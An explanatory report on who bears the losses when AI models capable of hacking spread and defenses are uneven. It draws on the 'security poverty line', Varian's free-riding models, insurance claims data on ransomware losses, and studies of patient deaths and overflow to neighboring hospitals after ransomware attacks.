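# Who bears the harm when AI models that can hack are released and defenses are uneven

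## The security poverty line and the economics of weak defenses

Much of cybersecurity is upkeep, such as installing updates, watching for intruders and keeping backups that can be restored. Banks and large technology companies have whole departments for this work, while many small firms, rural hospitals and town governments employ no one to do it. In 2026 AI developers produced models that can find flaws in software and work out how to break in through them. These models can also help defenders who have the money and staff to use them. Who gains and who loses as such models spread depends a good deal on conditions that predate them, above all which organizations can defend themselves and who bears the losses when defenses fail.

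### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens the security of software or equipment, and an exploit is a working way to use it. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw once installed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that many systems cannot be patched and that many others never get the patches available. Even a diligent administrator has a lot to install. Microsoft's September 2026 update fixed roughly 972 vulnerabilities, a record at the time (Schneier, 2026, *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*).

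A zero-day is a flaw with no patch yet, so good maintenance alone cannot fix it. An n-day is a flaw that has a patch, but some systems haven't installed it. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) observed that attackers often work out a flaw by studying the patch or the security notice. Publishing a fix therefore protects organizations that install it quickly but can increase the risk to those that don't.

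Ransomware gangs extort victims by locking their systems, stealing their data, or both. A gang that does both can threaten to publish the data even if the victim can restore its systems from backups.

An offense-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to materially help an attacker. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made such models famous in April 2026. It found flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands of developers had missed, and Anthropic gave it to a limited number of companies instead of the public, according to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Researchers at UC Berkeley then tested models on 898 known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120, according to Cleaveland (2026), in *Project Kaleidoscope*. Because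 those flaws were already public, the result is most relevant to organizations that patch late.

### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, who had run security for part of an investment bank and for the Texas Education Agency, coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011. In *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011), on the blog Idoneous Security, she applied it to organizations that cannot afford effective security, usually because they lack IT funds. According to TechSmart (2022), she later described four things an organization can lack: money, expertise, capability and influence.

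Lack of money is an obvious reason for weak defenses. Nather roughly surveyed what $2,000 would buy and found mostly the oldest and least effective products: firewalls, antivirus, and a scanner that lists faults the buyer cannot afford to fix. Hughes's *Lifting the world out of the cybersecurity poverty* cites a McKinsey estimate that smaller companies pay three to five times as much per employee as large ones, or more, for some kinds of tool.

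Expertise means knowing what to buy, how to run it and how to react when something unexpected happens. Even specialists disagree about what to buy. Security experts surveyed about the minimum set of tools gave lists ranging from four items to thirty-one, according to a summary of one of Nather's talks published by Jisc, which runs the British universities' network.

Capability is harder to see from outside. An organization may know what to do but be unable to do it. Joe Levy's *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* repeats Nather's example that nobody can secure a network that somebody else runs. Finally, influence is the power to make suppliers change their products or contracts, which a multinational has but a dentist's office does not.

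Real organizations usually lack several of these at once. Fisher-Titus Medical Center in rural Ohio has 99 acute-care beds and ended 2024 with a 1.1 percent operating loss. Linda Stevenson, its chief information officer, told a US Senate committee that she is also its chief information security officer, because most rural hospitals cannot afford a separate one (*Written Testimony of Linda Stevenson*, 2025). Larger suppliers offer her take-it-or-leave-it contracts. The three nearest hospitals are each about an hour away.

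In July 2021, Leonardtown, Maryland, a town of about 2,900 people, had no IT staff and bought IT services from a company called JustTech. JustTech used Kaseya's software for managing computers remotely. When the REvil gang attacked Kaseya, the town's systems went down too, although Leonardtown had no dealings with Kaseya, as StateScoop's *Maryland towns impacted in Kaseya ransomware breach* reported. A bigger security budget would have done little to help, because the town had no say over the software its provider used.

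Organizations with old equipment are another weakly defended group. The water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, serves about 22,000 people from a plant that dates to the 1930s, and it had never had outside help with cybersecurity before hackers struck one of its pumping stations in November 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that federal authorities called the hackers Iranian-backed and said they chose the device they attacked because it was Israeli-made. The damage was modest, at a little over $20,000, according to BeaverCountian's *Cyber Attack On Aliquippa Water Caused $20,000 In Damage*.

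A small firm can be much less able to absorb losses from an attack. ZEGO, a textile finisher with around 60 employees in Aschaffenburg, Germany, filed for insolvency in July 2026 after a cyberattack. CircleID notes that nobody has disclosed the type of attack, so ransomware is only a guess, and there is no public record of how good the firm's defenses were. Slashdot's *German Firm Files For Insolvency After Cybercriminals Shut Down Production* (2026) reports that six weeks without production were enough to make ZEGO insolvent, though it hoped to restructure and keep operating.

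Large organizations can also fall below the security poverty line. In *Buying down risk* (2022), Herr, Morgus and colleagues count large companies with thin margins among the poor, and they cite a 2019 US Senate report that found eight federal agencies badly underinvesting in security. Murphy and Stone likewise define a "trailing-edge organization" by its old software, few security staff and slow patching, not by its size. No one knows how many organizations are below the line, because no one has defined exactly where it lies. Herr and colleagues quote a British survey in which 36 percent of small and medium-sized firms placed themselves below it in 2019. Staffing is a firmer sign than self-assessment, and most of the roughly 35,000 local governments in the United States have one to three IT employees, if any, according to Route Fifty's *Why small municipalities have become cybercriminals'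 favorite prey* (2026).

Nather also thought security poverty sustains itself. Poor organizations run everything on old hardware until it breaks, and by then so many things depend on one another that untangling them can double the cost of moving to something new.

### Who can end up paying

The loss from an attack can come to rest in five places, and usually in more than one:

- The attacked organization pays for repairs and loses income. Route Fifty describes an unnamed town of 12,000 that refused a $350,000 ransom. Recovery took eleven weeks and cost far more than the ransom.
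- Its insurer pays up to the limit of the policy. Most smaller businesses set that limit at $1 million, according to an insurer that Claims Journal (2024) cites. The British haulier Knights of Old had cover close to that level and collapsed anyway.
- Customers or patients lose service, data or health. During one hospital outage, routine laboratory tests took up to 13 hours, according to Pierce (2023), in *Testimony of Katherine (Kate) Pierce*.
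- Neighbors, suppliers and business partners take the overflow. Pierce, a former security chief at a rural hospital, warns that diverted patients can overwhelm the hospitals nearby. Damage also travels along contracts: intruders reached the payment systems of the retailer Target through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor.
- Taxpayers cover the losses of public bodies. Herr and colleagues put the cost to Baltimore of a 2019 ransomware attack at more than $18 million.

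Insurance covers some of a victim's losses, but it gives less protection to the organizations most likely to need it. Pierce told senators that small rural hospitals often pay 35 to 75 percent more than larger ones for policies with lower limits and more exclusions.

### Why private spending falls short

Three of the five groups that bear the harm have no say in the attacked organization's security budget. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it an externality. Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution and traffic congestion, because the owner who connects one to the internet does not bear the full consequences. They cite an example from the economist Hal Varian. Around 2000, a typical virus used the infected computer to attack a company's website. A sensible person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping the hard disk, but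 might well not pay the same to stop one from attacking Microsoft.

An institution can spend heavily on security and still have poor incentives to prevent fraud. American banks generally had to refund disputed card transactions unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure, so customers bore the loss. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which Anderson and Moore attribute to staff becoming careless because they knew complaints would not be taken seriously.

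An externality explains why an organization spends too little, but deciding where additional money should go requires knowing how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had assumed contributions to a public good add up, and described two other rules. Anderson and Moore illustrate all three with a medieval city. In a war of attrition, all citizens' efforts add up (total effort). In a siege, where each family guards a stretch of wall, the laziest family decides the outcome (weakest link). In single combat between champions, only the best knight counts (best shot).

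Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models this for computer security. Each member i of a group makes an effort xᵢ, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the shared system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum of the members' efforts under total effort, the smallest effort under weakest link, and the largest under best shot. P(F) rises with F at a diminishing rate, and each member's expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ.

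Suppose a clinic, a town and a bank depend on the same payment network and currently put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into security (the numbers are invented). One more dollar would buy 1 unit at the clinic, 3 at the town and 2 at the bank. The clinic gains the least because nobody there has time to use the money well, and the town gains the most because it already owns tools it never switched on. The table shows the network's protection before and after someone spends that dollar.

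| How efforts combine | Now | Dollar to the clinic | Dollar to the town | Dollar to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (sum) | 16 | 17 | **19** | 18 |
| Weakest link (minimum) | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 9 | 9 | 9 | **11** |

Under total effort the dollar belongs wherever it buys the most, which here is the town. Under weakest link it belongs at the clinic even though the clinic uses money worst, and a dollar spent anywhere else is wasted. Under best shot it belongs at the bank. (The last answer holds only for small sums. Beyond four dollars the town, starting lower but improving faster, would make the better champion.)

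The three would not spend it that way if left to themselves. In Varian's total-effort case, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free ride. The total is always too small, because that member counts only its own benefit. The best-shot case has the same result. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in the laboratory, with free riding lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot.

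In Varian's weakest-link case, private and socially ideal effort coincide if all members have the same costs and benefits, but effort falls short when costs are unequal. If three members value the system equally and have costs of 1, 1 and 4, the best common level of effort is the one a member with the average cost, 2, would choose. The level they actually get is the one the member with cost 4 chooses. Members below the security poverty line can fairly be described as having a high cost of effort, which gives richer members a selfish reason to pay for the poorest member's defenses.

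Real software involves all three. Anderson and Moore treat writing a program as a weakest-link problem, since one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, and testing it as closer to total effort. One very good search for flaws in a widely used program looks like best shot, because a single finder can serve every user. Installing the resulting patch is different because each organization has to do it for itself. An unpatched clinic mostly endangers itself and its patients, unless it is connected to a larger organization.

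Varian also added an attacker to the model, and AI affects this version most directly. The outcome depends on each side's cost per unit of effort divided by what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks continue anyway. For example, if a clinic's ratio is 1/10 (0.10) and a gang's is 3/15 (0.20), the gang stays away. If an AI model that can hack cuts the gang's cost from 3 to 1, the gang's ratio drops to about 0.07 and the clinic becomes worth attacking. If the AI model also cuts the clinic's cost to a third, the clinic's ratio falls to about 0.03 and the gang leaves again. Varian's model is crude (one attacker, known stakes), but it suggests that a general release could leave well-staffed defenders no worse off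 while exposing those who cannot use the same tool to repair their systems. An organization's absorptive capacity is this ability to act on a tool or a warning, which requires staff, time and authority.

### Cannot pay and will not pay

Some organizations could defend themselves but choose not to. Moore's *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity* gives the example of infrastructure companies that connected their control systems to the internet to reduce near-term costs. The textbook remedy is to make such organizations pay for the harm they cause. One theory of liability makes the cheapest cost avoider pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Varian finds that this works when security depends on everyone's combined effort ("total effort"). It generally fails when security depends on whoever makes the least effort ("weakest link"), and courts then need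 a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if its care fell below a set standard.

Liability does much less to improve security at an organization that has nothing to spend. Stevenson argued that penalties on attacked hospitals divert money from patient care. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but Nather, who does not share that interest, made a similar point on Idoneous Security, writing that organizations below the line do the minimum that will satisfy the auditor. These organizations need cheaper services, products that are secure when they arrive, or public help such as grants and shared staff. Money alone may not be enough. Cleaveland cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security program as utilities working alone.

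Sorting organizations into the two groups is hard. Nather counts a hotel that rejects any security measure that would bother its guests as lacking capability, though an economist would probably call that a choice. Aliquippa's water authority had never had outside help with security, yet it was building a new plant for $18.5 million. Construction money can't always be spent on other things, but a lack of money does not seem to be the only reason for the neglect, since the authority's chairman said a cyberattack would not have made his list of ten things likely to go wrong.

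Stevenson said that many of her hospital's business partners lack robust security programs, that the larger ones refuse to change their contract terms, and that the government can fine the hospital if it cannot prove that it audits its partners. The partners are then best placed to fix the weakness, but neither fining the hospital nor giving it a grant would affect them.

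## Ransomware losses: what insurance claims and breach records show

Few victims publish what an attack cost them, but insurers keep records because they pay part of the bill. For Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), the telecommunications company's researchers analyzed 69,683 US insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. The claims came from CyberAcuView, an organization that major cyber insurers founded to pool their data, and 38,181 of them had recorded losses. Not all of them concern ransomware. Among firms with less than $25 million in annual revenue, ransomware accounts for 39 percent of claims and business email compromise for another 19 percent. (In the latter, a fraudster typically poses as a supplier and gets the victim to pay into the wrong account.)

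### How the study measures a loss

For each claim, the researchers added everything the insurer had paid or set aside to the policyholder's deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. If a clinic has a $10,000 deductible and its insurer pays $28,000, the loss is $38,000. The total excludes harm that the policy doesn't cover, such as a damaged reputation, so Verizon describes its figures as a floor.

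The researchers dropped claims on which the insurer had paid nothing and set nothing aside, because those losses are known only to be smaller than the deductible. This removes about 22 percent of small firms' claims but about 52 percent of larger firms' claims, probably because larger firms choose higher deductibles. The remaining data therefore tend to omit more of the larger firms' minor incidents, which makes their typical loss look bigger than it is.

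The worst losses, by contrast, can be understated. Big companies often stack policies, each covering losses above the limit of the one below, so the recorded loss is too low unless the dataset includes the top policy. Only about 0.7 percent of claims reached their policy limit, so this may have little effect overall, but it could matter for the few very large losses.

### Small sums, large shares of revenue

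The median loss was about $38,000 for firms with less than $25 million in revenue, $96,000 for those between $25 million and $250 million, and $283,000 for those above that. Firms in the top group have at least ten times the revenue of those in the bottom group, but their median loss was only about seven times as large, probably in part because some costs have a minimum. Across firms of all sizes, the median cost of incident response alone (investigators and other outside help) was around $25,000.

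Small firms fare much worse when losses are measured against revenue. One in ten small-firm claims involved a loss of about 3 percent of annual revenue or more, and one in forty involved a loss of more than 7 percent. (Verizon writes "as high as 3%" for the worst tenth, but the worst tenth includes the worst fortieth, so 3 percent must be where the worst tenth begins.) For mid-sized and large firms, even the worst fortieth of claims starts at no more than 2 percent.

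For a firm with $5 million in revenue, a loss of 3 percent of revenue is $150,000 and a loss of 7 percent is $350,000. Profit margins differ a lot between trades, so the table uses three assumed margins to show how many months of profit each loss would use up if the firm had no insurance.

| Loss to a firm with $5 million in revenue | 2% margin ($100,000 a year) | 5% margin ($250,000 a year) | 10% margin ($500,000 a year) |
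|---|---|---|---|
| $38,000 (median for small firms) | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| $150,000 (worst tenth begins) | 18 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| $350,000 (worst fortieth begins) | 42 months | 17 months | 8 months |

The median loss is unpleasant but survivable in every column. A loss in the worst 2.5 percent would wipe out more than a year's profit at a 5 percent margin, and three and a half years' profit at 2 percent. These comparisons somewhat understate the danger, because the firm has to find the cash within weeks but earns the profits over years. ZEGO, for instance, lasted only six weeks without production.

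Insurance shifts part of the cost of an incident from the victim to the insurer. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, and Carrier Management (2025) reported that payouts came to 69 percent of total incident costs for small and medium-sized organizations, against 32 percent for organizations of all sizes. That would leave the smaller organizations paying about three-tenths of the costs themselves. However, NetDiligence counts any organization with less than $2 billion in revenue as small or medium-sized, and the average revenue in that group is $108 million, so the 69 percent figure is weak evidence about a firm with $5 million in revenue.

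The same study shows that larger firms can lose more than Verizon's 2 percent. Two of the eight claims above $100 million came from organizations with less than $700 million in revenue, so each lost at least a seventh of a year's revenue.

Small firms can run out of insurance cover too. The largest 2.5% of their losses start at about $1 million, which is also their usual policy limit, so some of their worst losses may be larger than the claims data indicate.

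Lost income is probably another gap in the claims data. The three biggest categories of small-firm losses are response and recovery (40 percent), money that went to the attackers (29 percent) and losses of unknown type (13 percent). Business interruption, the insurers' term for income lost while systems are down, is the biggest category in manufacturing (31 percent) but isn't in the top three for small firms. Small firms may lose less to downtime, or their policies may cover less of it. Claims data can't show which, because they record only insured losses.

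Across all firms, business interruption rose from 21 percent of known losses in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024. Better record keeping could explain much of the rise, though Verizon treats it as real growth. In 2024, insurers began recording losses from a supplier's outage as a separate category, which made up 13 percent of known losses that year while the older category held steady.

The increase in total losses looks more solid. The median rose 80 percent, from roughly $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, while US consumer prices rose about 23 percent. AI models that can hack don't explain the increase, since even the latest claims predate Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview by about six months.

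### Most victims are small, but large firms are hit more often

Insurance claims show what an incident costs but not how likely one is. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, investigators and insurers. In its data, about 96 percent of the ransomware victims whose size was known had fewer than 1,000 employees.

Nearly all firms are small, so a high share of small victims doesn't show that gangs prefer small targets. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) counts 6,395,635 US employers with fewer than 500 employees and 21,041 larger ones. If gangs chose victims at random, about 99.7 percent would be small. Large firms are 0.3 percent of employers but 4 percent of known victims, so a large firm is about 13 times as likely as a small one to be a known victim.

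The comparison is rough because Verizon's data include public bodies and come from 145 countries, while the census covers only US firms. The size cutoffs also differ, though counting only US firms with at least 1,000 employees as large would leave fewer large firms and raise the ratio. More seriously, Verizon didn't know the victim's size in about two-thirds of all breaches. Where it did, 94 percent of victims of breaches of any kind were small, so ransomware victims hardly differ from other victims in this respect.

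Other sources also show that large firms face more attacks per firm, but their estimates of the difference vary widely. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 42 percent of micro businesses (fewer than ten employees) and 69 percent of large ones reported a breach or attack in the past year, a ratio of only 1.6. The survey counts attacks of any kind, however minor, but only those the business noticed.

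At the other extreme, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses incidents that became public through disclosures, company filings and lawsuits. It compares the number of incidents in each revenue group with the number of firms in that group. Its index is 0.53 for the smallest firms and 620 for those with more than $100 billion in revenue, a ratio of more than a thousand. Much of this gap must come from differences in visibility, since attacks on giant companies are hard to hide and an attack on a plumbing firm rarely enters any public record.

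The trend in Cyentia's data is more informative than the level. In 2009 the two figures were 0.24 and 3,600, so the gap has narrowed a great deal. The yearly probability of an incident has more than doubled for firms with under $100 million in revenue and has fallen by a third or a half for the largest firms (the study gives both figures). Cyentia Institute speculates that criminals may have moved toward many easy targets, or that large security budgets may have started to reduce incidents. Both explanations would fit Varian's model of attackers and defenders.

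Some evidence suggests that the most vulnerable firms are slightly larger than the very smallest. *Cyberattacks and Firm Size* (2025), from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, uses scores that the ratings company CyberCube calculates for thousands of companies. Exposure to attack rises steadily with revenue, but the security score dips for firms with revenue between $1 million and $10 million. The researchers argue that these firms are rich enough to attract attackers but often can't afford strong defenses. Very small firms score better mostly because they have little worth stealing, not because they are well defended. These findings come from a model rather than recorded attacks, so they deserve less weight than the insurance claims.

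A firm with $500 million in revenue that suffers the median large-firm loss loses about 0.06 percent of its revenue. For a firm with $5 million in revenue, the median small-firm loss is about 0.76 percent, or 13 times the share. But the large firm is about 13 times as likely to be hit, so on these numbers the two bear a similar burden relative to revenue over the long run. The calculation is crude and the close match is unreliable, because it mixes medians with two different definitions of firm size. Even if the burdens are similar, the large firm's losses are a fairly regular expense while the small firm's come rarely and all at once, so the small firm has more need of insurance.

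### Stopping attacks and paying ransoms

Size also affects what happens once attackers get in. For Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a polling firm surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organizations had been hit in the previous year. Among organizations with 100 to 250 employees, 34 percent stopped the attack before the criminals could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46 percent of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees. Sophos sells protection against ransomware and so has an interest in the subject, but its survey is one of the few that break results down by number of employees.

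Chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point gap between groups of 218 and 401 respondents. But the three groups in between all scored between 40 and 43 percent, so the smallest organizations stand out more than the largest do. Part of the gap may also come from differences in detection. A company with round-the-clock monitoring can count an attack that failed early, while one with a single IT manager may never learn of it.

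The largest organizations were almost as likely as the smallest to say that a shortage of security staff had contributed to the attack (40 percent compared with 43 percent). This supports Murphy and Stone's decision not to define trailing-edge organizations by size.

Public bodies appear especially likely to pay ransoms. According to Sophos, 72 percent of state and local governments whose data was encrypted paid, the highest share of any sector, compared with 32 percent of retailers. Sophos (2026) left out the encryption condition when it repeated the 72 percent figure in an online summary. If attackers encrypt governments' data as often as everyone else's (56 percent of the time), then about 40 percent of all attacked governments paid. The government sample is also probably small, since only 1,214 victims in the whole survey had their data encrypted, and they are spread over 14 sectors.

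A high payment rate among governments is still plausible because a town can't easily leave its emergency or payment systems down for weeks. Sophos suggests that governments pay so often because they are under pressure to restore public services. In the insurance data, ransomware accounts for 64 percent of public bodies' claims and 79 percent of their costs.

Ransom demands depend heavily on the victim's revenue. In the Sophos survey, the median demand was $140,000 for organizations with under $50 million in revenue and $5.7 million for those above $5 billion. Demands don't rise perfectly smoothly with revenue, but the pattern suggests that gangs look up what a victim can afford. An earlier Verizon analysis put the median opening demand at about 1.3 percent of revenue, which would be $65,000 for a firm with $5 million in revenue.

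Gangs demand less money from small organizations, but the demands are a larger share of revenue. A demand of $140,000 is at least 0.28 percent of revenue for any organization in the lowest revenue group, while a demand of $5.7 million is at most 0.11 percent for any in the highest. Small organizations also get smaller discounts. Those with less than $50 million in revenue typically paid 95 percent of the demand, compared with 83 percent for those above $500 million. The smaller discounts may be another example of what Nather called a lack of influence, though gangs could also have less room to cut a small ransom.

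Estimates of how many ransomware victims pay, and how much, differ by source. Sophos found that 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid, with a median payment of $769,000. Verizon found that 31 percent of victims paid, with a median of $139,875. The figures differ partly because Sophos surveys only organizations with at least 100 employees and calculates its rate only for those with encrypted data, where the pressure to pay is greatest. Both found that payments are getting smaller, and in Verizon's data the share of victims refusing to pay rose from 65 to 69 percent in a year.

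Some of the harm falls on employees and never becomes an insurance claim. Among leaders Sophos surveyed whose organizations had data encrypted, 41 percent reported more anxiety or stress in their IT and security teams about future attacks, 31 percent reported feelings of guilt, and 29 percent reported absences due to stress or mental health problems. The organization replaced the team's leadership in 21 percent of cases, while 36 percent of leaders said senior managers now gave the team more recognition. At a small firm, the person under this strain may also be the owner, with their own money at stake, but the survey reaches few such people because it only covers organizations with at least 100 employees.

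### Victims missing from the records

The apparent cost of an attack can vary greatly depending on which records are used. For recent incidents, Cyentia Institute reports a median loss of almost $3 million, while the median insurance claim in 2024 was about $110,000. Public records overrepresent large incidents because those are harder to keep quiet. Insurance claims are probably closer to a typical loss, but only for organizations that bought insurance.

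The Verizon and NetDiligence claims both exclude uninsured victims, who may lose more or less per attack than insured ones. Many are probably very small, which would make their losses smaller in dollars. But insurers ask applicants detailed questions about security, so organizations that can't answer them well are more likely to end up uninsured. Those organizations would then have weaker defenses and no insurer to cover part of the loss.

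Victims who pay quickly and quietly are hard to count as well. Ransomware gangs publish lists of victims to pressure them, and researchers often use these lists to measure the problem. Verizon compared such lists with payments into the gangs' cryptocurrency wallets and found that, for the median gang, the number of payments was only about 9 percent of the number of listed victims. Gangs pad their lists with old, borrowed and invented attacks, and they sometimes leave out victims who pay at once.

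Australia has tried to close this gap by law. Since May 30, 2025, businesses with annual turnover of at least 3 million Australian dollars have had to report any ransom payment to the government within 72 hours. This should eventually reveal many undisclosed payments, but most businesses below the threshold don't have to report, so the data will still miss most of the smallest victims.

Firms that closed are the hardest to find. Sophos interviews IT managers, so it misses companies that no longer exist. If a closed firm was insured, its claim may still be on record, but the recorded loss stops at about the policy limit. For a company like Knights of Old, that figure would leave out most of what the owners and employees lost.

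## Ransomware in hospitals: patients, neighboring hospitals and small practices

Insurance claims record what an attack costs the policyholder. When the policyholder is a hospital, much of the harm falls on patients, including some at other hospitals. An attack on a company that many hospitals and doctors depend on can spread the harm further.

### Deaths among patients already in the hospital

Ransomware cuts hospital staff off from electronic records, scans and laboratory results, but it doesn't necessarily make patients more likely to die. Staff can fall back on paper, and health economists have found that American hospitals provide a lot of treatment that doesn't improve health, so losing some of it for a week might do little damage.

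For *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) built a database of ransomware attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021, using breach reports, news coverage and a commercial monitoring service. They linked it to the bills that hospitals send to Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and some disabled people. In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks that hit 163 hospitals.

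Patient volume at attacked hospitals falls by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovers within three weeks, according to McGlave and colleagues' abstract, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2026). In the paper's earlier version, 26 percent fewer emergency patients arrive by ambulance, and outpatient imaging revenue falls by 44 percent. McGlave and colleagues estimate that the average hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66 percent of its annual total. For a hospital with a 2 percent profit margin, that equals a third of a year's profit, not counting the cost of any investigation or repairs.

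Measuring the effect on deaths is harder because the patients in hospital beds on any given day are sicker than the average patient of the previous weeks (people with minor problems go home quickly). The researchers therefore compared patients who were in bed at attacked hospitals when the attack began with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and already left. They made the same comparison at similar hospitals in the same state, excluding those close enough to receive diverted patients. At attacked hospitals, the patients in bed were about 4.0 percentage points more likely to die in the hospital than those who had left. At the other hospitals, the gap was 2.8 points. The 1.2-point difference is the estimated effect of the attack.

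An appendix by Neprash and colleagues shows that adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics barely changes the result. The table gives the adjusted estimates, including those from a second comparison with hospitals that were attacked later. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the appendix.

| Comparison hospitals | Attacks included | Added deaths per 100 patients | 95% range |
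|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals, same state | All | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 |
| Hospitals attacked later | All | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 |
| Similar hospitals, same state | Without the two largest | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 |
| Hospitals attacked later | Without the two largest | 1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 |

Normally about 3.7 of every 100 such patients die in the hospital, so the first two rows amount to a 34 to 38 percent increase in the death rate. All four estimates show an increase and are close to one another, so attacks probably do kill patients. The number of deaths is much less certain, because the true effect could plausibly be a third of the central estimate.

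The estimate also changed between versions. In the earlier paper, the main figure was only 0.77 points, and if attacks had no effect, there would be a 7 percent probability of a result at least that large in either direction. The later version uses a narrower set of comparison hospitals, which probably explains part of the change. The earlier paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some of the patients who died in the hospital may otherwise have died soon after going home, or the 30-day figures may be too noisy to show an effect of this size.

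*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the published study's total of 69 to 76 deaths of Medicare patients over the six years. That is about one death a month, or roughly one per attack. The total implies that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in attacked hospitals when the attacks began. Applying the first range in the table to them gives about 20 to 115 deaths. The total leaves out younger patients, older patients with private Medicare plans, and people who arrived after the attack began. Those who arrived later also had a higher death rate in the earlier paper, by about half a percentage point, but hospitals under attack turn some patients away, so those they admit may be sicker than usual.

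Some patients are harmed more than others. McGlave and colleagues estimated an increase of about 2.2 points for Black patients. For the 31 attacks in which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the increase was 1.3 to 1.9 points for patients of all races.

There is little independent research to check these estimates against. Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of attacks on health care but couldn't combine their results, because the studies measured different things and 40 of them were qualitative. Evidence from the 2017 attack on Britain's National Health Service is mixed. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no difference in deaths, while *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* linked the attack to higher hospital mortality that year.

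The review contains many examples of harm short of death. At one cancer center, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63 percent. In another case, the share of hip fracture patients who developed pressure ulcers in the hospital rose from 2.1 to 3.1 percent. The review also cites a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company that serves London hospitals. Because the attackers hit a supplier, the hospitals' own security could not have stopped the attack, which reportedly led to 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

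### Neighboring hospitals

A ransomware attack in San Diego in May 2021 tested Pierce's warning that diverted patients can overwhelm nearby hospitals. The attack disrupted Scripps Health's four hospitals there, which handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, for four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments that belonged to a different hospital system and whose computers worked normally throughout.

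| At the two neighboring emergency departments | Four weeks before | During the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment area (minutes) | 21 | 31 | 23 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Patients who were later admitted spent a median of almost 14 hours in the emergency department, up from about 10. Stroke patients got brain scans as quickly as before (18 minutes, compared with 19), so the hospitals seem to have protected the patients for whom minutes matter most. Stroke treatment times weren't visibly longer either, but too few patients were treated for a reliable comparison.

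The study has no comparison group, so some of the increase may have had other causes. Daily visits were still 10 percent above their earlier level in the month after the attack, when Scripps was working again. Compared with the average of the months before and after, visits during the attack were up 10 percent rather than 15, and ambulance arrivals were up 29 percent rather than 35. The increase in ambulance arrivals is still large, as one would expect when hospitals with a quarter of a region's capacity stop taking ambulances.

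A follow-up at the same two hospitals suggests that some of these patients fared much worse. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) covers people whose hearts had stopped before they reached the hospital. In the four weeks before the attack, 4 of 10 survived with good brain function, compared with 1 of 22 during the attack and 5 of 12 afterward.

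The combined figure for the two calmer periods was 9 of 22, compared with 1 of 22 during the attack. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the patients may have differed. Among all cardiac arrests, including those inside the hospital, 21 percent during the attack involved a heart rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, compared with 40 percent in the calmer periods. Patients with those rhythms are more likely to survive. Pham and colleagues also lacked complete data on ambulance times and whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation. Longer ambulance trips are a plausible cause of the worse outcomes, but the study can't establish it.

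Larger datasets confirm that patients move to neighboring hospitals after an attack, but they don't show that death rates rise there. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (Abouk and Powell, 2024) found that emergency visits in California between 2014 and 2020 fell at attacked hospitals and rose at those nearby. Nationally, McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients. About 4 percent of US hospitals were attacked in the six years studied, but about a quarter of hospital markets contained an attacked hospital.

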